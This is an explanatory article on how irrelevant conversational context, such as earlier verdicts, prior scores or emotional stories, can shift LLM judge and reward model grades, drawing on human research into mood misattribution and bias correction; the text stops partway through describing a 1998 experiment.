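# Does irrelevant conversational context affect language model judges and reward scores?

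## How models grade answers, and what counts as irrelevant context

A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Having people check its output is slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the checking to other models. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score an answer, give a verdict on it, or choose between answers. A reward model is trained to give an answer a single number, which developers use to train another model or to select the best of several outputs. Soumik (2026) points out in *Judging the Judges* that widely used benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval depend on LLM judges. Companies also use judges to filter content and to decide whether a draft needs another revision.

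Judges and reward models process their whole input, which often contains more than the question and the answer. It may include earlier conversation, old grades or notes about the user. If this material changes the grade even though it is irrelevant to the answer, identical answers can receive different grades, and the error then affects any benchmark ranking or training run that uses them.

### From an answer to a grade

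To set up an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt containing the grading criteria (the rubric), the question and the answer. In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. A template in OpenAI's developer documentation instructs the model to output 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. The template sets the pass mark at 0.5.

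In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to the same question and returns A, B or a tie. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers both pairwise grading and scoring, and reports that the choice between A and B can look decisive even when the two answers' average scores barely differ. A small influence could then change the winner. Other judges give a yes/no verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that label a user's request safe or unsafe under a written policy.

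Many pipelines turn scores into verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), the judge scores an answer from 0 to 5, and a score of 4.0 or higher counts as an acceptance, so a drop from 4.1 to 3.9 turns an acceptance into a rejection.

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score instead of writing a verdict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design. A short piece of code called the chat template first joins the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers that show where each message begins and whether it came from the system, the user or the assistant. The language model processes this sequence from left to right and computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token. A small added layer converts the last token's hidden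 state into the score. Because each hidden state depends on the tokens before it, the score depends on the entire conversation as well as on the answer. Developers train the model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The training formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

### How earlier material enters the input

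Suppose a software company uses a language model judge to check whether its programmers' code is ready for production. To spend less on tokens, the company sends the submissions one after another in a single chat, so the eleventh follows ten other programmers' code and the ten verdicts. The eleventh is a second attempt, and the company's software adds the attempt number and the previous score. The company also forwards the programmer's conversation with a chat assistant, which includes a message about the death of the programmer's dog. The assistant saves notes about users and inserts them into later conversations, and one of these notes mentions houseplants. The judge receives all of this as one long sequence, with the new code at the end.

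The example is invented, but its parts are common. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, a study of accumulated verdicts, describes batch grading in one conversation as common practice because of cost. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduce the stored score as two lines of metadata, which give the attempt number and the prior score. According to Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, judges that can run code or query a database before they decide usually receive a prompt that already contains something like a human reviewer's note or a label from a cheaper first screening. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines how saved notes about a user's preferences, some of them written by the model, affect answers to later questions on unrelated subjects.

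Developers often have good reason to give a judge the conversation history. A judge cannot tell whether "the second one" is a good reply without the question that came before it. One yes/no prompt in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) therefore places the chat history ahead of the two texts the judge compares. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-5, the full conversation. In case the assistant's earlier replies distracted the judge, it also includes a second version in which the judge received only the user's earlier messages.

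### A test for irrelevance

Some context helps a judge and some does not, so "irrelevant" needs a definition that does not depend on how the judge reacts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an edit to the item under judgment construct-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same after it. The same test can be applied to the text around an answer, which is irrelevant if a correct grader, applying the stated criteria, would give the answer the same grade with or without it.

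Under Chen and colleagues' definition, relevance depends on the criterion. Rewriting a casual sentence in a formal register should not change the verdict if the judge is checking whether a claim fits its evidence, but should change it if the judge is grading tone. *MemAdapter* (2026) gives an example of a stored fact that is relevant to one part of an answer and irrelevant to another. A memory that the user is a cardiologist may properly influence how a model words its advice, but it should not lead the model to choose treatment A when the patient's own data favour treatment B.

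The length of a passage also doesn't determine whether it is relevant. Changing two words can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Likewise, a page about a dead dog may be irrelevant in a case where a brief note that the patient is pregnant is decisive. Nobody can judge irrelevance from the text alone, because calling text irrelevant is a claim that it doesn't change the correct grade. Chen and colleagues have human annotators decide which edits change the verdict, arguing that using a model would be circular when models are what the experiment tests.

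A judge that never changed its verdict would pass any test of irrelevant context but would be useless, so Chen and colleagues also measure the response to relevant edits. With seven judges set to a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same after about 94% of the edits that should not matter and changed after only 32% of the edits that should. Alloula and colleagues ran a similar comparison with added context. They gave 13 judges short explanations of slang and events too recent for the models' training data, and the judges' average F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose by 0.06. When they paired each request with an explanation that belonged to another request, performance did not notably drop. This is evidence that judges can ignore irrelevant text, at least when it is dry and explanatory. But an aggregate score can hide individual verdicts that flip in opposite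 directions, and the judges that changed their verdicts most often after relevant explanations tended to do so after irrelevant ones too.

### Four cases

A sad story about the programmer's dog before a code review is irrelevant if the criterion is whether the code is ready for production, because the story doesn't change how dangerous a security hole is. It would be relevant if the rubric also covered how kindly the review addresses the programmer, or if the story contained a fact about the code.

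Ten rejections of other people's code are also irrelevant, provided the company does not grade on a curve. The definition refers to the correct grade, which depends on the code itself, and the judge can see the code. A run of bad submissions can raise the odds that the next is bad, but that helps only someone who has to guess. In Temkit's experiment it would not help even then, because the experimenter fixed the share of rejections in the history and put the same test items after every kind of history. Earlier verdicts might still be relevant because they show how strictly the company means "ready for production", an objection that has some force where the criterion is vague. Temkit asked five outside annotators to sort the test items into clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous, and for code review their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A borderline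 item under a loose rubric may have no single correct grade for the context to leave unchanged.

An earlier score for the same answer is harder to classify. The correct grade does not depend on what another grader thought, so by the strict definition the score is irrelevant. Yet, unlike the rejections of other people's code, it is evidence about this very answer, and a fallible grader might be more accurate by giving it some weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. In their own experiment, they drew the prior scores at random between 0 and 3.99, so the scores contained no information about the answer, but they presented them to the judge as the results of a genuine evaluation. A shift under those conditions demonstrates anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number or label on a later judgment, and shows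 that the second grade is not independent of the first. It does not show that the judge used its information unreasonably. The metadata also described the answer as a revision, so a low score could have belonged to a worse draft. Whether the judge should ignore an earlier score depends on the purpose of the second grade. A company that wants to pool opinions may prefer some movement towards earlier scores, but one that wants an independent check should write into the criteria that they do not count, which makes any such movement an error.

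Distressed users who ask for advice are the most difficult case, because context about them can change the correct grade. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a judge rated answers to health and money questions on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) repeated the comparison on 5,657 real ChatGPT conversations, with profiles drawn from each user's earlier chats. Adding the profiles raised the share of conversations that the judge rated high-risk from 29.3% to 44.9%. In one conversation, a user asked how to respond to messages from a former partner. The judge gave the sympathetic reply 6 out of 7 without the profile, and 1 with the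 profile, which disclosed severe suicidal thoughts.

A judge should consider the profile when grading safety for this particular person, but the user's distress should not affect a grade for factual accuracy. A lower safety score could reflect a correct assessment of the risk, or a general tendency to grade more harshly after a distressing text. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue for the former because likelihood of harm, severity of harm and adequacy of safeguards all moved in the direction of more risk, but generally harsher grading would produce that pattern too. Kempermann and colleagues found no drop for users of low vulnerability, but this does not settle the question either, since those users' profiles are presumably less distressing to read. The stronger evidence is that high-risk ratings rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the country, against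 14 to 24 points for emotional wellbeing. In one fitness conversation, the assistant had recommended heavy lifting to a user whose profile recorded surgery on the small intestine. Such a medical conflict suggests that facts in the profiles account for much of the shift. For the emotional conversations, separating the two explanations would require a comparison that holds the facts fixed and varies the emotional wording.

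### The context effect

The quantity to measure is the change in the grade of a fixed answer:

context effect = s(answer, context) − s(answer, no context)

Here s is the grade, averaged over repeated runs because a judge can grade the same input differently each time. The second term is the fresh-context baseline, the grade the answer receives with no earlier conversation in the input. If a piece of code averages 4.2 in a fresh chat and 3.8 after ten rejections, the context effect is −0.4. For yes/no verdicts, s is the proportion of runs that end in "yes", and for pairwise choices it is the proportion that favour answer A. Temkit, for example, ran each item ten times per condition and subtracted the baseline proportion. Alloula and colleagues instead measure the share of verdicts that flip, which includes changes in both directions but doesn't distinguish between them. With a reward model,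 the difference must be interpreted more carefully, because a context that raises the scores of two competing answers equally doesn't change the preference between them.

Irrelevant context should have no effect, so any consistent effect is bias. The correct effect of relevant context is not zero, and the experimenter rarely knows what it is, which is why the distressed user makes a poor first test. A comparison with an empty context also mixes the effect of the added text's content with the effect of adding any text at all. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of which news outlets AI agents cite, separates the two by using a memory about a houseplant. Across six models, it produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes, whereas memories about the user's preferred outlets or politics did shift citations.

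Several better-known biases of LLM judges differ from the effects of irrelevant context. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of the slot in which it appears. Soumik tested it with pairs of identical answers and found at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that the judge always picks the first. Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of content. In the same tests, it ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to prefer the shorter answer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests nine biases, including sentiment bias, which concerns emotional wording inside the answer, whereas a context effect occurs with the answer unchanged. All four can appear in a fresh chat with no history. Sycophancy, the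 tendency to agree with the user, does often depend on earlier messages, but it is a response to an opinion that the user has expressed. Irrelevant context, such as a mention of a dog's death or ten verdicts on other people's code, contains no opinion about the answer.

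## The misattribution experiments on mood and judgment

Irrelevant circumstances can also affect people's judgments. A teacher who has quarrelled with a neighbour may mark an essay more harshly. Psychologists call the teacher's irritation incidental affect, a feeling whose cause is unrelated to the thing being judged. Misattribution is mistaking a feeling caused by one thing for a response to another, as when the teacher takes the irritation for a reaction to the essay.

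*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports the two best-known experiments on misattributed mood. They tested whether a passing mood changes how satisfied people say they are with their lives, and whether the change disappears when people have another explanation for the mood. If an explanation removes the effect in people, telling an LLM judge where an influence comes from might work too, and would add only a sentence to the prompt. But later studies with far larger samples have found much smaller effects of mood and weather, so the 1983 experiments are more useful for their design than for their numbers.

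### Memories or feelings

By the late 1970s, psychologists had an explanation for why sad people might give gloomier judgments. Alice Isen and colleagues, and separately Gordon Bower and colleagues, proposed that a mood brings matching memories to mind. On this account, a sad person asked about their life remembers events such as a failed exam or a lost friend, and gives a low rating because of those memories. In their 2003 retrospective *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore recall that this did not seem quite right to them, because life simply felt better on good days, without much selective remembering.

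Schwarz and Clore took up a suggestion by Wyer and Carlston (1979) that feelings can serve as information. People can't review their whole lives in the few seconds before answering a survey question, so they may instead ask themselves, in effect, "How do I feel about this?" and read their present mood as part of the answer. This account became known as "mood as information".

Earlier experiments had shown that feelings from an outside source can affect judgments of other people. Gouaux had shown participants happy or sad films, and Griffitt and Veitch had put theirs in a hot, crowded room, to see how the resulting feelings changed their liking for others. Clore's own early theory held that people come to like whoever is present when they feel good, but he wondered why, in that case, everyone doesn't fall in love with the paymaster. One possibility was that such feelings influence a judgment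 only when people do not notice where the feelings come from. Consistent with this, Zillmann's work on "arousal transfer" had found that leftover physical arousal affected unrelated judgments only while people were unaware of its source. Schwarz and Clore borrowed a technique from these arousal studies, offering people an alternative explanation for what they felt.

The two accounts predict different results when people are given an explanation for their mood. If mood works by bringing sad memories to mind, the explanation should make no difference, because the memories are still there and are still facts about the person's life. If people use the feeling itself as information, someone who thinks "I feel low because of this room" has no reason to treat the feeling as evidence about life and should give it less weight. Psychologists call this discounting. Someone who feels low in a room that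 supposedly cheers people up should instead conclude that things must be very bad and rate life even lower, which is called augmentation.

### Experiment 1: the soundproof room

Schwarz and Clore needed something that students would accept as a cause of both good and bad moods. It also had to be something that could plausibly act slowly, since the students' moods would change only as they became absorbed in a memory. They considered placebo pills, ions in the air and lighting before choosing a small, dark, soundproof room in Clore's basement laboratory at the University of Illinois. An earlier researcher had used the room for hearing experiments with monkeys.

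The 61 students thought they were in a study of memory for sound. The experimenters told some of them that earlier participants had complained of feeling "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room. They told others that earlier participants had felt "elated" and "kind of high", and told a control group nothing about side effects. They added that the psychology department was concerned about the reports and wanted everyone who used the room to fill in a questionnaire about it. Each student then listened to three-note piano sequences and tried to memorise them.

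During the 25-minute wait before the recognition test, the experimenters asked each student for help with an unrelated "Life-Event Inventory". The student described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, then answered general questions about their happiness and satisfaction with life as a whole, which the experimenters said they might include in the inventory. The experiment was designed to measure these answers. There were six groups of about ten students, one for each combination of the two kinds of event and the three versions of the room story.

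| Event described | Story about the room | Prediction if memories drive the rating | Prediction if the feeling is information | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | It makes people tense | No change | Higher rating (discounting) | Higher |
| Sad | It makes people elated | No change | Lower rating (augmentation) | Lower |
| Happy | It makes people elated | No change | Lower rating (discounting) | No change |
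| Happy | It makes people tense | No change | Higher rating (augmentation) | No change |

Each prediction in the table is relative to students who described the same kind of event and heard no story. Without a story, students who had written about a sad event reported less happiness and satisfaction than those who had written about a happy one. When sad students could blame the room for their mood, the difference disappeared. The story did not change what happy students reported.

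The design deliberately favoured the memory account. Describing a sad event in detail brings sad memories to mind whether or not mood also does, and the room story explained only the feeling. If the memory account were right, the memories should still have influenced the ratings, but they had little effect once students discounted the feeling.

The room story was also false. Students who believed it replaced one misattribution with another, by crediting the room with a mood that came from writing about a memory. The second experiment tested something much closer to source naming, which means pointing out the true cause of a possible influence before the judgment.

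### Experiment 2: the weather

Schwarz and Clore worried that the procedure was artificial, so they repeated the test using weather as the source of mood. They took telephone numbers from the student directory and called students on selected sunny and rainy days. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, when students came out to play Frisbee for the first time in months. The rainy days came after several days of renewed low cloud and rain.

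An interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town asked 84 participants about their satisfaction with life and then their current mood. In one version, the interviewer did not mention the weather. In another, the interviewer asked in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In a third, the interviewer said that the study was about how weather affects mood. This again made six groups, averaging 14 people each.

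Participants reported more satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy days, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. As in the soundproof room, drawing people's attention to a possible source of their mood raised the ratings of those in a bad mood and did not change the ratings of those in a good mood. The interviewers had not worked out what the remark about the weather did, and thought only that people are obviously happier when the sun shines.

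The original explanation for this asymmetry was that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so a bad mood is unusual and makes them look for a cause. If that were true, an unexplained bad mood should also distract people from other tasks. Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack tested this by giving happy and sad participants strong or weak persuasive arguments. The sad participants examined the arguments more carefully than the happy ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicted. Schwarz and Clore accept that their initial interpretation was "off the mark".

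A simpler possibility is that the students in a good mood were close to their usual mood and so had little to discount. The asymmetry could also be chance, since each group had only 10 to 14 people, though it appeared in both experiments, which makes chance somewhat less likely. The 1983 explanation is not a good enough reason to expect the same result with LLM judges, but the asymmetry is worth testing for, because it would mean that a warning corrects for negative context and not for positive context.

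### Relevance by default

Schwarz and Clore argue that people can use a feeling, such as one caused by rain, to judge their life without first deciding, consciously or otherwise, that the feeling is about their life. Whatever comes to mind while they are thinking about something seems relevant to it by default, because its relevance would explain why it came to mind. People question that relevance only if something noticeable in the situation prompts them to, such as a remark about the weather.

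The same principle applies to thoughts. When people realise an earlier task has put an idea into their heads, they tend not to use it, although later work on awareness and correction shows that they can also overcorrect. This slightly weakens the argument from naming the source, because if people can discount thoughts as well as feelings, an effect could disappear even if a feeling didn't cause it. The objection applies less to the soundproof room experiment than to the telephone interviews, because what participants were told about the room explained tension but not the sad memories. For LLM judges, the principle may be more useful than the theory of mood, since it can be tested without assuming that a model feels anything. It predicts that a judge will use anything in its context that isn't marked as irrelevant.

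Schwarz and Clore argue that people are less likely to misattribute an emotion than a mood, because an emotion usually has a clear cause. A person is angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. They suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into a general irritation with no obvious cause. By this reasoning, a human reviewer who has just read about the death of a programmer's dog knows why they feel sad, so the sadness should be less likely to lower their opinion of the code than the bad mood of a reviewer who has spent the morning reading mildly unpleasant messages. If LLM judges behaved the same way, a single dramatic story would be a weaker test than a long conversation with a negative tone.

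The theory also covers feelings other than mood. In one experiment, people who recalled many examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only a few, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding many examples as a sign that they were not very assertive. When participants could blame the difficulty on a distraction, those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive. Here too, the feeling lost its influence once people had another explanation for it, but in this case they relied instead on what they had remembered.

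A good mood does not always produce a better rating. Martin and colleagues pointed out that if people feel happy after a story that was supposed to make them sad, they will judge the story a failure. Schwarz and Clore reply that the feeling still indicates that the story was enjoyable, and that only the criterion for judging it has changed, much as a sweet cookie makes a poor salty snack.

*The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on incidental affect, describes an experiment that is harder to explain in this way. Participants who sat in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly than those in an unpleasant room, but were less satisfied with their housing. Their ratings of life moved towards the room (assimilation), while their ratings of housing moved away from it (contrast), presumably because they compared their housing with the room. Because the same context can push two ratings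 in opposite directions, an average across criteria could hide both shifts.

### The weather effect in larger samples

The weather experiment became one of the most cited results in social psychology. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) puts the difference in ratings between sunny and rainy days at 1.7 points on a 10-point scale. Individual ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of about 1.69 points, so the effect was about one standard deviation. For comparison, people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ in life satisfaction by about 1.5 points on the same scale.

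Much larger surveys have shown no effect of that size. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 responses in an Australian household survey and found an effect close to zero. Lucas and Lawless (2013) used a sample of almost one million US residents and found no systematic effect of weather on life satisfaction.

Simonsohn examines three differences between these surveys and the original experiment that might be used to defend the 1983 result. One is that Schwarz and Clore chose days for their contrast, whereas the surveys covered ordinary days throughout the year. But the original difference in ratings came from low ratings on the rainy days, and those days resembled the days before them. Lucas and Lawless also found that unseasonable days, and days unlike the recent weather, did not have larger effects.

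Survey respondents also answer many other questions before the one about life satisfaction, and may already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had been awake for hours before the phone call and had presumably made plenty of other judgments by then. He concedes that the explanation could still hold if the effect of the weather on mood wears off with each judgment and then slowly returns during the day. The Australian ratings had a slightly smaller standard deviation than the students' ratings, 1.52 against about 1.69, which counts against the possibility that a national sample is too varied to reveal the effect.

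Simonsohn goes slightly too far in concluding that the data are "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction. Other large surveys find small effects. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, report statistically significant effects in two Canadian health surveys, with stronger effects among women and people in poor health. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a study by Liu, Zhang and Zhao that matched interviews with nearly 30,000 people in China to local sunshine records. People reported slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days, while sunshine after the interview date had no such relation to their answers.

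Even these small effects may not be misattribution. In the Chinese data, the relation was stronger for people who work outdoors, and a sunny day can actually improve life for a farmer or a builder. To show misattribution, a study would have to find that the effect shrinks when someone mentions the weather, and the large surveys did not test this.

In a 2013 email to Simonsohn, Schwarz argued that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, with weather and life satisfaction serving only as examples, and that the supposed replications did not even measure mood. He is right that those surveys cannot refute the theory. But the experiment relied on the weather to change people's moods. *The effects of weather on daily mood*, a diary study of 1,233 people, found that temperature, wind and sunlight affected negative mood. Simonsohn, who cites a review of several such studies, calls the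 effect of weather on mood "really tiny". If so, it is hard to see how the weather could have lowered life satisfaction by a full standard deviation through mood alone, and Schwarz's reply does not make that effect more believable.

### Replications that changed mood directly

A better way to test the theory is to change people's moods in the laboratory and measure the effect on their ratings. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews this work. Yap and colleagues (2017) collected as many of the earlier experiments as they could find, and these averaged only 11 participants per group. The reported effects were typically 1 to 2.5 standard deviations.

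Lucas argues that effects of this size are implausible. The procedure has to change mood, and the mood then has to change the rating, so the final effect should be smaller than either step. If writing about a sad event lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, then the writing should lower satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations. But the published effects on satisfaction were as large as the typical effects of such procedures on mood, or larger.

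Small samples can produce such exaggeration even when every experimenter is honest. With 11 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. If journals mostly publish significant results, most published effects will be at least that large, even if the true effect is a small fraction of it. Lucas adds that experiments with very similar designs used different analyses and emphasised different comparisons, giving researchers more chances to find a significant result.

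Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the effects were not significant. The combined estimate was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average in the original studies. On the scale of the weather experiment, that would be about a quarter of a point instead of 1.7 points.

The combined estimate is more informative than the number of non-significant results. A study with 110 people per group, ten times the original average, would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15. A small but real effect would therefore produce mostly non-significant results. Lucas himself concludes that mood has a weak effect on life satisfaction judgments.

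Other designs also suggest that mood has a modest influence on judgments of life satisfaction. Eid and Diener (2004) measured people's mood and life satisfaction repeatedly over three months. Mood fluctuated considerably, but life satisfaction did not, and temporary changes in life satisfaction were only weakly related to changes in mood. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* also questioned people repeatedly in daily life and found a more substantial overlap between current feelings and satisfaction. But the design was correlational, so a good event could have improved both.

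Askim and Knardahl (2021), in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, used pictures and music to put 67 employees into positive, neutral and negative moods, and asked them the same questions about work, health and personality in each mood. Mood somewhat influenced answers to only four of the 20 questions: those on job overload, support from co-workers, satisfaction with personal development, and agreeableness. The researchers had expected mood to affect answers about work and health but not personality, so the results did not closely match their predictions.

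This experiment is a weaker test of misattribution than it appears. Askim and Knardahl told the employees in advance that the pictures and music might influence their mood, and one of the pictures stayed on the screen while they answered. According to the mood-as-information theory, people who know why they feel as they do should discount the feeling. The small effects could therefore mean that mood has little influence on such answers, or that the participants corrected for their mood.

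### What survives of the theory

Later evidence contradicts the strongest version of the theory. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, claimed that answers to questions about happiness and satisfaction do not reflect a stable inner state. They argued that people form these answers on the spot from whatever information is accessible, which results in "pronounced context effects". But when Lucas, Freedman and Cornman asked people about their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, the questions in between had no major effect on the second answer. Both answers also correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with the same people's answers from earlier years, which would be hard to explain if momentary context largely determined the answers.

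Deaton (2012) found in a large Gallup survey that people reported moderately lower life satisfaction when the interviewer had just asked them about politics. Nobody has established why, and the effect may have nothing to do with mood. It disappeared when the interviewer asked a question in between that turned people's attention back to their own lives, without anyone having to explain where the influence came from. This is some of the best evidence that preceding material can change a human rating.

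The milder claim, that people sometimes use an unrelated feeling as evidence, remains plausible. Simonsohn says that the failure of the weather result does not refute mood as information, and Lucas notes that the processes described by mood as information have affected judgments in many other circumstances. Life satisfaction may be especially hard to influence. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) argue that people nearly always have the important parts of their lives in mind, such as health and relationships, so a passing reminder adds little. Someone grading unfamiliar code has no such settled opinions about it and may be easier to sway. The small effects in the replications and the large effects of 1983 are therefore both poor guides to the size of context effects in grading.

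The evidence that an explanation removes the influence is weaker still. The 1983 experiments tested this with groups of about 10 to 14 people, and found a far larger mood effect than the replications did. To show that an explanation completely removes an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups (good and bad mood, with and without the explanation). A much smaller experiment could easily find no significant effect of mood after the explanation, even if the explanation had done nothing.

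The design of the experiments is still useful for testing LLM judges. Schwarz and Clore kept the judgment the same, varied an influence that should not have mattered, and separately varied whether people had an explanation for it. An experimenter can likewise keep the answer fixed, change the emotional tone of the earlier conversation, and add or omit a warning that the tone might influence the judgment. The comparison needs all four combinations of tone and warning, because a warning might make a judge stricter or more lenient even when the context contains nothing to correct for.

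## When naming the source removes the bias in people

The 1983 experiments suggested that people stop using a feeling once they know it came from somewhere else. Other research on warnings has been less consistent. Wilson and Brekke reviewed it in 1994 and found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" (quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*).

Naming the source may work only under certain conditions, which would explain much of the disagreement. People have to notice the influence, regard it as irrelevant, want to correct for it and be able to. They also need to know roughly its direction and size, because someone who overestimates a bias may overcorrect and end up with the opposite bias.

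### Noticing the influence

Many of these experiments use priming, in which an experimenter brings an idea to people's minds in one task and measures its effect on a later, apparently unrelated one. Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh (1987) found that participants who could not recall the priming sentences tended to judge in line with them (assimilation), whereas those who could recall them were more likely to judge in the opposite direction (contrast). But the experimenters measured recall without manipulating it, so recall may not have caused the contrast. Perhaps making a contrasting judgment takes more thought, which helps people remember the sentences.

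In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) dealt with this problem by reminding only half of their 83 students of the priming task. The students listened to tones, marked each as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. Four of the ten words were synonyms of "friendly/helpful" for some students and of "dishonourable" for others. After a number puzzle, half of the students spent 40 seconds answering questions about the tones and words, such as how many words were adjectives. Everyone then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, and rated how likeable he was on a nine-point scale.

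| | After "friendly" words | After "dishonourable" words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |

The reminder did not mention bias or connect the words with Thomas, yet it reversed the effect. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the table suggests, because each group had only about 20 students. Strack and colleagues also present the reversal as their hypothesis in one part of the paper and call it unpredicted in another. There was no reversal when students described Thomas in their own words after the reminder, since those descriptions were equally positive whichever words the students had heard.

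People may also notice an influence more easily when it is recent. In a study by Ottati and colleagues (1989), answering a specific attitude question moved people's answers to a later general question closer to their specific answer if more than five unrelated questions came in between, and further from it if the general question followed immediately. This fits the idea that people correct for an influence while it is still obvious, but they may also have taken the general question to mean "apart from what you have just told me".

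### Judging it irrelevant

People who notice an influence may still treat it as informative. In the assertiveness experiments mentioned earlier, from *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990), people took difficulty in recalling examples of their own behaviour as evidence about their character. The researchers tried two ways of getting people to discount this difficulty, and only the second worked.

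In the first attempt, 158 students recalled either 6 or 12 examples after hearing that most earlier participants had found the task easy or that most had found it difficult. This information had no significant effect on how the students used the feeling of ease or difficulty, even though a student who struggles with a task that everyone finds difficult should learn little from the struggle. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the students did not think other people's experience was relevant. Someone who easily remembers many occasions of giving in to others may be bothered by it even if everyone else can do the same.

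In the second attempt, 78 women listened to meditation music while they recalled the examples. The experimenters told some of them that the music made assertive behaviour easier to remember, and others that it made unassertive behaviour easier to remember. A student who struggled to recall 12 assertive examples could therefore blame the music if she had been told it brought unassertive behaviour to mind, and one who easily recalled six could credit the music if she had been told it helped.

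When students could not attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, those who recalled six examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves 5.6 on a nine-point scale, against 4.5 for those who recalled 12. When they could attribute it to the music, the order reversed, to 3.9 and 4.8. Most of the change came from students who had found the task easy. Their average rating changed by 1.7 to 2 points, compared with only 0.3 or 0.4 points for those who had found it difficult. The usual summary, that people ignored the difficulty once they could blame it on something else, therefore describes the smaller change. Even the larger differences are uncertain, because each group had only nine or ten students.

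*The availability heuristic revisited* reports a similar result with 28 undergraduates. They gave the lowest frequency estimates when they believed an irrelevant circumstance had helped them recall examples, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them.

Correctly naming the source of a feeling can fail to remove its influence if the feeling still seems relevant. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* reports that Gasper and Clore (1998) found that chronically anxious people kept relying on their current mood even when its true source was obvious. Schwarz and Clore cite the same research as evidence that discrediting a feeling removes its influence. The two accounts are compatible if only the less anxious participants discounted their feelings. Someone who is anxious most days has some reason to doubt that the source the experimenter points out fully explains today's anxiety.

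People who normally pay little attention to their feelings also kept using their mood. The explanation seems to have made them notice a feeling they would otherwise have overlooked. Naming a source can therefore strengthen an influence that was weak or absent before.

### Guessing the direction and size

Petty and Wegener's flexible correction model (1993) describes what people do when they suspect a bias. They look for a possible source, form a theory about the direction and size of its influence, and, if they are motivated and able, adjust their judgment in the opposite direction. The adjustment can therefore move a judgment towards the context or away from it. According to the model, people correct for the bias they believe in, which may differ from the real one.

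Vaughn and Weary (2003), in *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*, describe Wegener and Petty's test of the model. People generally believe that thinking about tropical holidays makes the weather in the American Midwest seem worse by comparison. When the experimenters told participants to correct for the influence of the holiday locations, without saying which way it worked, they rated the Midwestern weather more favourably.

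People sometimes correct for a bias without being told to. In *When the expectations from a message will not be realized*, participants read a message that gave them high or low expectations of a drink before they tasted it. The message influenced how they judged the drink only if they did not believe that expectations affect experience.

A mistaken theory can create a bias where there was none. In two experiments, Petty, Wegener and White (*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, 1998) asked students at Ohio State University to read a speech in favour of compulsory exams before graduation. The speaker had worked at the rival University of Michigan and either praised Ohio State's students or compared them unfavourably with Michigan's. Just before the students rated the proposal, the experimenters told half of them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence their answers.

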